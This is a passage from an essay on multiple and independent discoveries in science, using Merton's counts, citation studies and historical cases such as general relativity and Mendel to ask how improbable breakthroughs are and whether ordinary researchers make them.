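Allowing for news also changes the estimate of nulltons. Suppose, as Merton thought, that every discovery will be made eventually. Someone makes it first, and the others keep working until they hear about it. Let *w* be the average number who succeed before hearing the news. A doublet has one latecomer and a triplet has two, so triplets divided by doublets equals *w*/2 instead of *m*/3. Merton's counts give a *w* of about 0.57. On this model, 57 per cent of discoveries are singletons, 43 per cent are multiples and none are missed. It predicts about 10 quadruplets, compared with 11 from the single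 Poisson curve with a mean of 0.85.

So the same list fits about equally well whether 43 per cent of possible discoveries are never made or all of them are made. Simonton found much the same thing in 1986 with six simulations that added complications such as communication and varying chances of success. The simulations gave similar relative numbers of doublets, triplets and so on, but different numbers of nulltons. This seriously weakens his 1978 conclusion that many discoveries are never made, because that conclusion came from the choice of model and not from the counts.

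### Why proofs come in pairs

In *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?* (2011), the computer scientists Richard Lipton and Ken Regan ask how a theorem can stay unproved for decades and then get two independent proofs at almost the same time. For example, Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the prime number theorem in 1896, which gives the approximate number of primes below any large number.

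Lipton and Regan assume that proofs arrive at a constant average rate, and that a second proof counts as independent only if it comes before news of the first has spread. If other researchers would produce half a proof per decade on average, and news takes three months to spread, the chance of a second independent proof is about 0.5 × 0.25/10, or 1 in 80. They then made more generous assumptions, allowing a year for news to spread and estimating the rate from how long five famous problems had gone unsolved. These times ranged from 6 to 53 years and averaged about 27. With one proof about every 25 years, the chance of a second within a year is about 4 per cent. They were still puzzled, because pairs of independent proofs seemed more common than that among the big results they knew.

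The mathematician Timothy Gowers objected in the comments that a problem's difficulty can change, often from hopeless to reasonable because someone has found a new tool. His example was the Poincaré conjecture, a question about three-dimensional shapes. Only one person solved it, but he thought Richard Hamilton's earlier work had made it much easier and a second independent solution considerably more likely.

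Suppose the model is changed so that a problem cannot be solved for 24 years, and then a new tool lets researchers produce one proof every two years on average. Once the first proof appears, the chance of another within a year is 1 − *e*⁻⁰·⁵, or 39 per cent. Someone who knew only that the problem had been open for about 25 years would have estimated 4 per cent.

One reader described a case from 1984, when the editors of a mathematics journal received four announcements within a few days of the same new way to tell knots apart, now called the HOMFLY polynomial. Recent work by Vaughan Jones had inspired all four groups. The reader thought mathematicians could easily have found the polynomial in the 1960s, but apparently nobody had a good reason to look until Jones published. If that is right, a discovery can be technically easy for twenty years and still be very unlikely.

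The editors persuaded the four groups to publish a single paper with six authors. A database that counts papers would record that as a singleton, a discovery by one team. This makes *m* look smaller than it was, as do the multiples that publication cuts short.

### Schmookler's doubts about the lists

The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that the compilers of these lists often mistook different inventions of the same broad type for a single invention. If two inventors build steam engines that work differently, it doesn't follow that either would have built the other's engine.

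The objection is sound, and the cases of energy conservation and the light bulb show how easily different discoveries can be counted as the same one. Suppose a random half of the discoverers had really found something else, and a historian removed them from the counts. The remaining counts would still follow a Poisson distribution if the originals did, but with half the mean. Researchers would make only 7 per cent of discoveries more than once, instead of 21 per cent. But *p* would only fall from 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 2,400, which adds one bit of improbability. Schmookler's objection therefore matters a great deal for estimating how common multiples are, but much less for roughly estimating how improbable they were.

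Simonton argued in 1978 that the lists may also greatly underestimate the number of multiples, especially those with only two or three discoverers. A discovery with nine claimants is hard to overlook, but an obscure second discoverer can stay unknown for a century. Missing doublets would make the estimate of *m* too large, because it is based on the ratio of triplets to doublets. If there were twice as many doublets as Merton found, and he had found all the triplets, *m* would be about 0.43, the same as after the strict historian's review.

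### What the chance includes

Even an accurate value of *p* would need interpreting, because it combines the chance that a researcher takes up a problem with the chance of then solving it. Suppose 1 researcher in 100 takes up the problem. Then 10 of the 1,000 are working on it, and each has about a 1 in 12 chance of success. Of the 10 bits, between 6 and 7 come from choosing the problem and about 3.5 from solving it. If half the field is working on it instead, choosing the problem accounts for 1 bit and solving it for about 9, because each researcher has about a 1 in 600 chance of success. Merton's counts fit either case. For someone who has already been given the problem, only the chance of solving it matters, which is about 1 in 12 in the first case and 1 in 600 in the second.

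Chance also affects individual researchers, who may try many ideas before one works. Simonton's *Scientific Creativity* (2021) defines an idea's creativity as the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: its originality (how unlikely it was to come to mind at the start), its usefulness, and its surprise (how little the scientist knew beforehand about whether it would be useful). An idea that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 has a creativity of 0.32. Because one low score is enough to make the product low, most ideas come out close to zero and only a few score high. Scientists therefore have to produce more bad ideas to get more good ones.

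This is a definition rather than a measurement, and it makes creative ideas improbable partly because it counts improbability in their favor. But it is a useful reminder that the chance of a discovery can be calculated per idea as well as per researcher. If each of the 1,000 researchers tried 100 ideas, the chance per idea would be about 1 in 120,000, or 17 bits instead of 10. A system that chose among researchers' whole careers would need much less selection than one that chose among their individual ideas.

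Finally, the calculation assumes that every researcher had the same chance of making the discovery, but the counts are also consistent with unequal chances. If 20 of the 1,000 researchers each had a chance of about 1 in 22 and the other 980 had none, triplets would be just as common relative to doublets as they are on Merton's list.

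## Whether ordinary researchers make the discoveries

The discovery of calculus did not depend on Newton, because Leibniz made it independently. But Leibniz also built a calculating machine, worked out binary arithmetic and became one of the most important philosophers of his century, so his success is poor evidence that an average mathematician of 1670 could have done the same. This is the main objection to the third premise, that ordinary researchers doing ordinary work take the steps that lead to breakthroughs.

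Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers and only the best one can make a certain discovery. Being the best of 10,000 corresponds to log₂(10,000), or about 13.3, bits of selection. If two people make the discovery independently, being one of the best two was enough, which is 1 in 5,000, or about 12.3 bits. A second discoverer therefore lowers the talent the discovery may have required by only one bit. Lowering it by two bits takes four discoverers, and only 34 of the 264 discoveries on Merton's list had four or more.

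The large citation study by Li and colleagues does not answer this objection. They take their multiples as support for the view that discoveries arise from historical context rather than isolated genius. They suggest that if Turing's version of the limits of logic had not prevailed, Church's could have, and science would still have advanced. That is a fair point about Turing, but Church was one of the leading logicians of the century and supervised Turing's doctorate, so the pair is not evidence about ordinary logicians.

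### Kelvin and thirty others

Merton thought that one genius is equivalent to many lesser scientists. His example in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) is the physicist Lord Kelvin, who was involved in at least 32 multiple discoveries. It took 30 other scientists to contribute what Kelvin contributed alone. Merton wrote that Galileo, Newton, Faraday, Gauss and most Nobel laureates were also involved in many multiple discoveries. On this account, a genius makes unusually many discoveries, each of which somebody less gifted could have made.

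The count can't show that, because it includes only discoveries that somebody else also made and leaves out anything that only Kelvin could have done. For the discoveries it does include, Kelvin was replaceable, but by people few would call ordinary. In 1961 Merton had named a dozen of the other 30 scientists, and he called seven of them, including Hermann von Helmholtz, Henri Poincaré and Lord Rayleigh, men of undeniable genius. He considered the other five talented but not of the highest order. One of those five was Gabriel Lamé, whose name is on the Eiffel Tower.

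The historical record probably leaves out many ordinary co-discoverers. Nobel laureates told the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman that when a famous scientist and an unknown one find the same thing, the famous one usually gets the credit. One physicist recalled being irritated by this early on, and admitted to probably benefiting from it now. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse "unto every one that hath shall be given". John Waterston, who taught naval cadets in Bombay, worked out much of the theory of gases in the 1840s, and the Royal Society rejected his paper as "nothing but nonsense". Another committee rejected a paper by Rayleigh when his name was missing from the manuscript, but saw its merits after learning he had written it.

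### The Ortega hypothesis

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in 1930 that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of astoundingly mediocre people. Sociologists now use the name "Ortega hypothesis" for the claim that great advances rest on many minor contributions by average researchers. The gene-editing tool CRISPR looks like an example. Biologists noticed odd repeated sequences in the DNA of bacteria, worked out what they were for, turned the mechanism into a tool and then improved it. Much of the credit for working out what the sequences were for belongs to Francisco Mojica, a little-known microbiologist in Alicante. Several journals rejected his paper before one published it in 2005.

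In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the claim on physics. They took the most cited paper by each of 84 physicists and identified who wrote the work it cited. Nintil's *Newton hypothesis*, a review of the evidence on a science blog, reports their results. Physicists in the top nine departments made up 21 per cent of the profession and received 60 per cent of the citations. Those with at least one award made up 26 per cent and received 70 per cent, between six and seven times as many per head as physicists without one. Less important papers also cited eminent physicists disproportionately. The Coles concluded that a small number of people produce the work on which later discoveries build, and tentatively suggested that physics could train far fewer researchers without slowing down.

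Still, 40 per cent of the citations went to physicists outside the top nine departments. The Coles replied that such people are easy to replace. They thought it would be hard to find someone else to do the work of Murray Gell-Mann, who proposed quarks, but much easier to replace a scientist he cited once. If so, many people can take the minor steps but few can take the major ones, which counts against the third premise.

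Stephen Cole later changed his mind about training fewer physicists. In *Little science, big science revisited* (1985), he and G. S. Meyer counted the assistant professors hired by American physics departments between 1963 and 1975, a period in which hiring rose sharply and then fell. If talent were scarce, the larger groups of recruits should have contained a smaller share of useful researchers. But the share whose work was cited at least once within three years stayed about the same. More hiring therefore produced more contributors, but one citation is too low a bar to show whether it also produced more physicists like Gell-Mann. According to Nintil, 45 per cent of those hired from 1963 to 1965 received no citations in 11 years.

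Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, used a much larger sample of about 870,000 papers from 2003 and nearly 10 million references. They ranked each paper by its citations over five years. If Ortega was right, top papers and middling papers should cite middling work equally often. If the Newton hypothesis is right, top papers should cite earlier top papers more than middling papers do. The name comes from Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants. Bornmann and colleagues found the pattern the Newton hypothesis predicts in all four broad fields they studied, though it was much weaker in the physical and social sciences than in the life and health sciences, where it was strong. According to Nintil's reading of the charts, more than half of the references in the top 1 per cent of life science papers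 went to other papers in the top 1 per cent.

Researchers might cite famous papers just because they are famous. To check this, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new for anyone to know how many citations they would get. The pattern barely changed. But the researchers citing those papers knew who had written them and in which laboratory, so reputation could still have played a part.

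Other evidence suggests that prestige has only a small effect on citations. The economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues looked at what happened to scientists' existing papers after the scientists received a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. According to Nintil, papers at least two years old gained no extra citations. Papers from the year before the appointment gained about three, and that gain shrank to one after ten years. This makes it more reasonable to treat citations as a sign of useful work, at least on average.

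A bigger problem for this argument is that Bornmann and colleagues ranked papers, while the third premise is about people. An obscure researcher can write a paper in the top 1 per cent. Bornmann and colleagues also acknowledge that a notable share of the work that top papers cite is middling, and that nobody knows whether the top papers could have been written without it.

Scientists also don't always recognise a giant's work when they begin to build on it. *Correlated Impact Dynamics in Science* (2023) makes *the Newton hypothesis* look weaker by counting only the citations that earlier work already had when the new research took place. Work that later became highly cited often had four or fewer. For example, some of John Goodenough's early work had fewer than 15 citations when physicists began to pay attention to it in the mid-1990s, and it then became very influential. But Goodenough also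 went on to share a Nobel Prize for lithium-ion batteries, so an overlooked paper may still be the work of an exceptional scientist.

### How much researchers differ

In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors who publish *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*². For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. Nintil cites a 2014 study by John Ioannidis and colleagues that counted about 15 million scientists who published at least once between 1996 and 2011. The 1 per cent who published every year accounted for 40 per cent of all papers and 87 per cent of those with more than 1,000 citations.

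These figures imply that a paper from the steady group was about ten times as likely to pass 1,000 citations as a paper from anyone else, so the group's number of highly cited papers is not explained by output alone. However, many of its members probably run laboratories and are listed as authors on papers by the people they employ. Money and good students also go to researchers who have already done well.

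Large differences in output don't require large differences in any one ability. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, found in 1957 that a few researchers at the Los Alamos and Brookhaven laboratories published far more than the rest. He explained this by treating a researcher's output as the product of eight abilities needed to publish a paper, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop. In this model, someone who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at all eight would publish 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much.

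Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate ability from luck in the careers of 2,887 physicists. After allowing for how much each physicist published at different ages, they found that the paper with the greatest impact was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence. For someone with 50 papers, each has a 1 in 50 chance of being the best. But some physicists' papers consistently did better than others'. Sinatra and colleagues therefore modelled a paper's impact as

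impact = *Q* × *p*,

where *p* is luck, which follows the same distribution for everyone, and *Q* is a number that differs between scientists and stays the same throughout a career. The model predicted scientists' later citations and prizes well.

A modest advantage in *Q* matters most for rare successes. Suppose that the logarithm of luck follows a bell curve, as the model assumes, and that one paper in six has at least 2.7 times the typical luck. If a hit needs 20 times the impact of a typical researcher's typical paper, a typical researcher will write about one hit in 730 papers. Someone with twice the *Q* needs only half as much luck and will write about one in 94. Eight typical researchers publishing at the same rate would produce about as many hits as the better one. This is close to Merton's idea of a genius, and it shows that effort can make up for a moderate difference in talent.

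It is less clear that *Q* measures talent. Sinatra and colleagues estimated it from citations, so it may include the benefits of a popular subject or a rich laboratory. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) offers an explanation that does not involve talent, in which scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references. The simplest version of that model does not fit the physicists' records, but an extended version can reproduce the pattern that led Sinatra and colleagues to propose *Q*. The assumption that *Q* stays constant is also doubtful, because *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) describes periods when a person's work does much better than usual.

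### When a star dies

The best test of whether a field needs its exceptional people would be to remove them and see what happens. Azoulay and colleagues came close to this in a 2010 study of 112 eminent life scientists who died early. After the deaths, their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. Evidently the stars had contributed something their collaborators could not easily replace.

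In 2019 Azoulay and colleagues studied what happened to scientific fields after the deaths of 452 star scientists. The stars' collaborators published less in those fields, but other researchers published about 8 per cent more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of these researchers had worked in other fields and drew on different earlier research. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the stars.

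This is good evidence that a field can do without one eminent person. It is weaker evidence that others would have made that person's discoveries, since the newcomers brought different ideas. It also doesn't show that the newcomers were average researchers, because all the other exceptional people remained after each death.

In *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, the philosopher of biology Telmo Pievani argues that little-known scientists are more likely to make the most surprising discoveries, because established knowledge constrains the thinking of eminent ones. He calls this a clue, not a proof. Even if it is true, a little-known scientist is not necessarily an ordinary one; Albert Einstein, for example, was a patent clerk in 1905.

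### Talent and effort on one scale

Picking the best of 10,000 researchers takes about 13 bits of selection, as does picking the best of 10,000 attempts by one researcher. A large field involves both kinds of selection, because its members differ and each makes many attempts. Which kind matters more depends on whether talent or luck varies more.

Suppose that an idea's quality is the researcher's talent, *Q*, times luck, as in Sinatra and colleagues' model, and that one idea in a million (20 bits) is good enough for a breakthrough. The table gives the most likely combination of talent and luck behind such an idea, assuming the logarithms of both follow bell curves. "Half as wide" means that talent's curve has half the standard deviation of luck's.

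| Spread of talent compared with luck | Discoverer's talent | Luck of the idea |
|---|---:|---:|
| Half as wide | 1 in 60 (6 bits) | 1 in 94,000 (17 bits) |
| Equally wide | 1 in 2,600 (11 bits) | 1 in 2,600 (11 bits) |
| Twice as wide | 1 in 94,000 (17 bits) | 1 in 60 (6 bits) |

The bits in each row add up to more than 20 because other combinations of talent and luck would also have been enough for the breakthrough. In the first row, the discoverer is one of the better people in the field, and the breakthrough comes mostly from the large number of attempts. In the last row, a field of 10,000 would probably not contain anyone that talented, and more attempts by average researchers would hardly help.

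Citations can't show which row is closest for breakthroughs, because the ability to make one may vary much more than the ability to write a well-cited paper. Lists of multiples can't show this either, because they leave out the people who tried and failed. Merton did not know how able researchers had to be to solve a hard problem, but he thought that anyone who worked seriously on routine problems, which he called the small change of science, was bound to solve them.

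Some of the best scientists' skill may be teachable. Nearly all the laureates Zuckerman interviewed stressed the importance of choosing the right problem, and they typically said they had learned how to choose from the people who trained them. Of 55 American laureates, 34 had worked under other Nobel Prize winners when they were young. This doesn't prove that judgment can be taught, because able students also seek out the best laboratories. But if the laureates are right about the importance of choosing the problem, a less gifted researcher who gets a well-chosen one from someone else avoids part of the difficulty.

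The third premise is very doubtful if "ordinary" means average. It is more plausible if "ordinary" covers all trained researchers in a large field, including the one in 60 and perhaps the one in 2,600. How rare a discoverer is depends heavily on the comparison group. Calculus had two discoverers among the roughly 100 million people in Europe, which is 1 in 50 million, or about 26 bits. If 50 people could read the necessary mathematics, the two discoverers were 1 in 25 of that group, or less than 5 bits.

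For the argument about AI, it also matters whether the researcher's actions were ordinary, and even a very rare researcher may take only ordinary steps. Suppose one researcher in six has a 50 per cent advantage at each of Shockley's eight tasks, and the advantages are independent. Only about one in 1.7 million will have all eight (a rarity of about 21 bits), yet every step that person takes may look familiar to colleagues. A plan that only one researcher in 1.7 million would consider is equally rare, but colleagues would have much less experience to judge it by.

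## Discoveries that no one else was close to making

A discovery credited to one person might otherwise have been made by someone else a month later, or not for a century. The counterfactual delay is how much later a discovery would have come without the person who made it. *Everything You Need to Know About Historical Counterfactuals* (2023), an introduction from the University of Turku, uses the example of the astronomer Arthur Eddington, whose team measured how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight during the eclipse of 1919. If Eddington had lost his faith in humanity and not made the measurement, someone else would probably have observed the effect soon. Astronomers from the Lick Observatory in California had already tried twice, and they succeeded at the eclipse of 1922, so the delay would have been about three years.

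If everyone else together has a 5 per cent chance of making the discovery each year, they will take 20 years on average. A delay that long can mean that the step was hard or that few people were looking. If 100 people were looking, the discovery would have taken them about 2,000 researcher-years. That is about 11 bits of selection if each researcher-year counts as one draw. If only five people were looking, it would have taken 100 researcher-years, or less than 7 bits.

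### Candidates

In 2024 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked readers of the forum LessWrong for *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*. He reasoned that researchers who want their work to matter should study such cases, because a discovery makes little difference if someone else would soon have made it. He suggested special relativity, penicillin, Louis Pasteur's germ theory and Claude Shannon's information theory.

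Special relativity is a poor candidate for a discovery that no one else was close to making. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré published their main papers on the mathematics in 1904 and 1905, although Wentworth thought they had it twenty years before Einstein. Einstein later said that the theory was "ripe for discovery" in 1905, according to a reader who quoted him in a reply to *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*.

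Whether anyone else was close to Alexander Fleming's 1928 discovery depends on whether it is described as the discovery of penicillin or of antibiotics. Scientists had noticed some thirty years earlier that moulds can kill bacteria, but nobody had turned this into a medicine. Other researchers were looking for antibacterial drugs in the 1930s, however, and by 1943 they had found streptomycin in soil microbes. Without Fleming, doctors might have waited a long time for penicillin, but they probably would have had other antibiotics before then.

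Wentworth's case for Pasteur is that microscopes had existed for two centuries before anyone put the germ theory together. But parts of the theory existed earlier. Agostino Bassi showed in 1835 that a fungus causes a disease of silkworms. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis sharply reduced deaths in a Vienna maternity ward by making doctors disinfect their hands, although he did not know that living organisms caused the deaths.

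Shannon's work is the best of the four examples. In 1948, the year he published, several engineers worked out similar formulas for how much information a noisy channel can carry, and Norbert Wiener published a very similar measure of information. None of them had Shannon's central theorem, that suitable coding can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below the channel's limit. But with that many people so close to part of the theory, it is hard to believe that the rest would have taken decades longer without him.

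Another reader pointed out that a singleton is hard to verify unless it was neglected or lost for a long time, because publication stops others from finding it independently. The work of the mathematician Évariste Galois nearly meets this test. When he died in 1832, aged twenty, he left a method for deciding which equations can be solved by a formula using only ordinary arithmetic and roots. It was not published until 1846, and apparently nobody else found it in those fourteen years.

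The spherical Earth is a more extreme case. According to an article that one reader quoted, only the ancient Greeks discovered it, and everyone else learned of it from them, directly or indirectly. In the sixteenth century, Jesuits were still trying to persuade Chinese scholars that the Earth was round. Yet Chinese astronomers had measured how the length of a noon shadow changes from north to south, the kind of evidence Eratosthenes used to calculate the size of the Earth. They assumed that the ground was flat and used the shadows to calculate the height of the Sun. They had good enough observations and geometry for well over a thousand years without concluding that the Earth is round.

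### General relativity

In Einstein's theory of gravity, matter curves space and time, and falling bodies follow the curvature. Einstein started in 1907 from the idea that a person in free fall feels no weight. In 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann proposed describing gravity with ten numbers at each point that together specify the local geometry. Einstein still needed the right equations to connect the geometry with matter, and he presented them in Berlin on 25 November 1915. Five days earlier, the mathematician David Hilbert had presented what look like the same equations in Göttingen.

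This multiple is less remarkable because Hilbert did not work independently. He had invited Einstein to Göttingen that summer to lecture on the unfinished theory. In *The Relativity of Discovery*, Sauer (1998) uses printer's proofs stamped 6 December to reconstruct what Hilbert had in November. Hilbert began with a single quantity, the "world function", and required its total over space and time to stay the same when the fields change very slightly. Equations for gravity follow from this requirement by a standard calculation. They are Einstein's equations if the part of the world function that describes gravity is the curvature, as it is in Hilbert's published paper.

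But someone cut a piece out of the proofs, probably the piece where Hilbert specified the world function, and the surviving pages do not contain the explicit equations. They also include four extra conditions, which hold only in certain coordinate systems and which Hilbert later dropped. According to *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023), Hilbert added the equations after reading Einstein's paper of 25 November, which he cited. Sauer concludes that Einstein could not have taken his final step from Hilbert's paper.

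Hilbert was therefore very close, and may already have had equations equivalent to Einstein's without writing them out. But he got the problem and the geometrical approach from Einstein. That November, his colleague Emmy Noether wrote that he was about to lecture on "his Einsteinian differential invariants". The episode is good evidence that one of the best mathematicians alive could take the last step once Einstein had taken the earlier ones, but not that anyone else would have taken those earlier steps.

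Giulini and Straumann (2006), in *Einstein's impact on the physics of the twentieth century*, ask what would have happened if Einstein had left physics in 1912. Other physicists were trying to fit gravity into special relativity, and Gunnar Nordström had a theory that described gravity with one number at each point, while Einstein's used ten. Pitts (2017), in *Progress and Gravity*, argues that until the evidence came in, physicists had better reason to believe Nordström's theory than Einstein's, because it was much simpler and Einstein's arguments against theories of this type were wrong.

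Observation eventually ruled out Nordström's theory. Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain. General relativity predicts that figure, while Nordström's theory predicts a turn about a sixth as large in the opposite direction. Pitts notes that Nordström's supporters could have blamed unseen matter for the discrepancy. They could not have explained the bending of starlight, because their theory predicts none.

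Physicists could then have tried more complicated fields. One modelled on electromagnetism also gets Mercury wrong, and its energy has no lower limit, so it may be unstable. The next type is called spin-2, and Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli discussed its equation in 1939. From the 1950s, Suraj Gupta, Robert Kraichnan and others worked out how such a field could interact with matter. The only consistent way gives Einstein's equations. Giulini and Straumann think that physicists would have found general relativity by this route, but much later. Pitts quotes the physicist Hans Ohanian's estimate of a delay of about twenty years. The dates suggest a longer delay, since Fierz and Pauli's paper came 24 years after Einstein's equations and Gupta's first paper on the subject 39 years after.

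These physicists already knew where the route led, so their success is little evidence of how long someone without Einstein's theory would have persisted. Still, the route consists of familiar steps: try the simplest field, find where it fails, and try the next. The case of general relativity is good evidence that nobody else was close to the theory in 1912, but weaker evidence that finding it required an extraordinary leap.

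### Mendel

Historians can measure the delay before others repeated Mendel's work, because few people who might have done so knew about it. De Castro (2016), in *Johann Gregor Mendel*, describes eight years of experiments with more than 15,000 pea plants. When Mendel crossed round-seeded plants with wrinkled-seeded ones, all the offspring had round seeds. When those offspring self-fertilised, about one in four of the resulting seeds were wrinkled. Mendel explained this by supposing that each plant has two factors for the trait, passes on one at random, and has wrinkled seeds only if both factors are for wrinkled.

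Mendel's work took a garden, patience and some arithmetic. British breeders had seen traits disappear and return in peas in the 1820s but had not counted them. Darwin did count the plants in a similar experiment with snapdragons. He got 88 of one kind and 37 of the other, not far from three to one, but did not recognize what the ratio meant.

Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and de Vries, Correns and Tschermak announced the same laws 34 years later. That gap is about how long it took someone else to make the discovery only if the three men found the laws independently, which is doubtful. De Castro writes that de Vries may have concealed how much he learned from Mendel's paper. According to *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth* (2022), Correns first encountered the paper in 1896. According to *The Rediscovery of Mendel's Laws of Heredity*, Tschermak quickly prepared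 an abstract of his own work after he received the other two men's papers.

If the botanists who rediscovered Mendel's laws in 1900 needed his 1866 paper to work them out, the true delay before an independent discovery was longer than 34 years. It was probably not much longer, because the English biologist William Bateson was already analysing crosses in terms of separate traits in the 1890s.

Moore argues in *The "Rediscovery" of Mendel's Work* that botanists knew Mendel's paper and considered it typical science. In his account, it became famous because de Vries and Correns were quarrelling over priority, which led others to read importance into it. Mueller Wille (2018) reports that Mendel's stated aim was to find a law for how hybrids form and develop. Some historians treat him as a late member of an eighteenth-century tradition instead of the founder of genetics. If Moore is right, Mendel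 and the botanists of 1900 made different discoveries and there is no delay to measure. That conclusion goes too far, because Correns, who had good reason to emphasise a difference, said Mendel had given "exactly the same explanation" as he and de Vries had.

Mendel was far ahead of other biologists, but as one of Wentworth's readers observed, he seems to have made little difference. Biologists began to use his laws only when other people were ready to discover them.

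### Inventions that came late

For some inventions, every prerequisite existed for centuries before anyone made them. A favourite example of Anton Howes, a historian of innovation, is the flying shuttle, which John Kay patented in 1733. Before Kay, weavers passed the shuttle through the threads by hand, and wide cloth took two people. Kay put a box at each side of the loom and a cord in the middle, so one weaver could send the shuttle across by jerking the cord. This needed little more than wood and string. Howes says that weavers had missed the idea for thousands of years. It is fairer to count from about 1100, by which time Europeans had the type of loom Kay improved, but the gap is still six centuries.

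The bicycle is a less clear case, which Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, examined in *Why did we wait so long for the bicycle?* (2019). Karl von Drais built a two-wheeled machine in 1817 that riders pushed along with their feet. Inventors added pedals in the 1860s, and the modern design, with a chain to the back wheel, arrived in 1885. Crawford points out that early inventors were trying to build a heavy, four-wheeled carriage powered by people, when they needed something more like a mechanical horse. He also gives some weight to better materials and parts, such as metal tubes and ball bearings. The 1885 bicycle therefore could not have been built in 1500, but a wheelwright at that time could probably have built Drais's machine, which was mostly wood.

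Mathematics has similar cases. If one divides each angle of any triangle into three equal parts, the two dividing lines nearest each side meet at a point, and the three points form an equilateral triangle. Nobody seems to have noticed this before Frank Morley in 1899, although people had been studying triangles for more than two thousand years.

In *Novelty Requires Explanation*, the programmer David MacIver suggests how to explain such gaps. If many people had a long time to find an idea, somebody probably would have, so a new idea needs an explanation, such as a small field, a recent prerequisite, a technique from another subject, or early attempts that fail badly enough to put people off. MacIver applies this to his own design for testing software. He guesses that at most 200 people were working on that type of testing, for perhaps twenty years. An only slightly simpler version of his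 design also failed completely on the easiest test.

The flying shuttle fits this account only if one counts the people trying to improve looms rather than the people using them. Howes thinks very few people tried, because most never consider improving their tools, and those who do tend to pick up the habit from someone else. Suppose that ten million weavers missed the idea, but only one in 100,000 ever tried to improve the loom. Then Kay was one in ten million among weavers (23 bits) but one in 100 among improvers (less than 7 bits). These invented numbers illustrate how an idea can go unfound for centuries even if it is easy to find for anyone who looks. The definition of "reachable" used here assumes that somebody is working on the problem.

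Sometimes an invention has no use when it is made. Pievani describes how the French chemist Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask in the early 1900s and saw that the pieces stayed together because a solution inside had dried into a film. He set the discovery aside and returned to it only when the growing car market had created a need for shatterproof glass.

### Science on two sides of a border

Wars can keep researchers from hearing about one another's discoveries for years, so they offer a rough test of whether separate groups would make the same discoveries. Clancy describes a study of the First World War by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018). Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and conferences between the two sides largely stopped. The share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent.

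Iaria and colleagues translated paper titles into English and used the words to estimate how similar the papers' topics were. For each paper, they found the five most similar titles from its own side and the five most similar from the enemy's. Before 1914, American papers were about as similar to papers from Germany and its allies as to other American papers. During the war, the gap widened every year. It stopped widening when journals began to circulate again but did not close completely.

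If everyone had been heading for the same next steps, the two sides' research should have stayed more similar. But the war also gave them different problems. Germany, cut off from imported nitrates, had reasons to work on chemistry that its enemies lacked. Titles also show only what people worked on, and four years is a short time to test whether one side would eventually have found what the other did.

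The Cold War lasted much longer. Soviet and American mathematics had drifted far apart by the time the Soviet Union collapsed, according to Borjas and Doran (2012), whose study Clancy also describes. Andrei Kolmogorov had built a school in Moscow from the 1930s, and his student Vladimir Arnold founded a branch of geometry there. Americans did much less work in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in the country who might know how to solve it. He then asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

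Some important results were discovered independently in the Soviet Union and the West. Leonid Kantorovich developed the essentials of linear programming, a method for making the best use of limited resources, in Leningrad in 1939, and George Dantzig developed it in the United States in 1947. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow each discovered that a fast method for solving any one of a huge range of hard computing problems would give a fast method for all of them.

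Neither these examples nor Diaconis's problem was chosen at random. Clancy observes that the low rates of scooping, taken literally, would imply that Americans had missed most Soviet results. He notes that when the two groups met, the total number of mathematics papers and their citations changed little, perhaps because the most important ideas had already crossed the border or been found independently on both sides. He suggests checking how many of the 100 most cited Soviet papers that had not reached the West had an American counterpart. That would be a much better test than either set of anecdotes.

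### Sudden jumps in technology

If progress comes in small steps, measures of technology should usually rise smoothly. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on a search for exceptions by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The researchers examined 37 technological trends and measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. They found ten events with jumps that were clearly more than 100 years, and another five with jumps of 10 to 100 years. The ten include the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor from 1987.

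Ten in 37 trends is a lot, but the researchers were looking for jumps, so the proportion would probably be lower in trends picked at random. A jump also doesn't imply that only one group could have made it. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. Between 1911 and 1973, the highest temperature at which one worked rose from 4 to 23 degrees above absolute zero, or about 0.3 degrees a year. A new family of materials raised it to about 35 degrees in 1986, and a year later a team in Texas and Alabama reached 93. At the old rate, that 58-degree rise would have taken about 190 years. Yet a group in Beijing found a similar material at almost the same time, because both groups had read about the 1986 discovery and were trying related compounds.

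So progress can be very uneven even when the steps are ordinary for the people who take them. How much a step achieves depends on how nature works, and a routine change of ingredients happened to achieve a great deal.

### Could science have taken another course?

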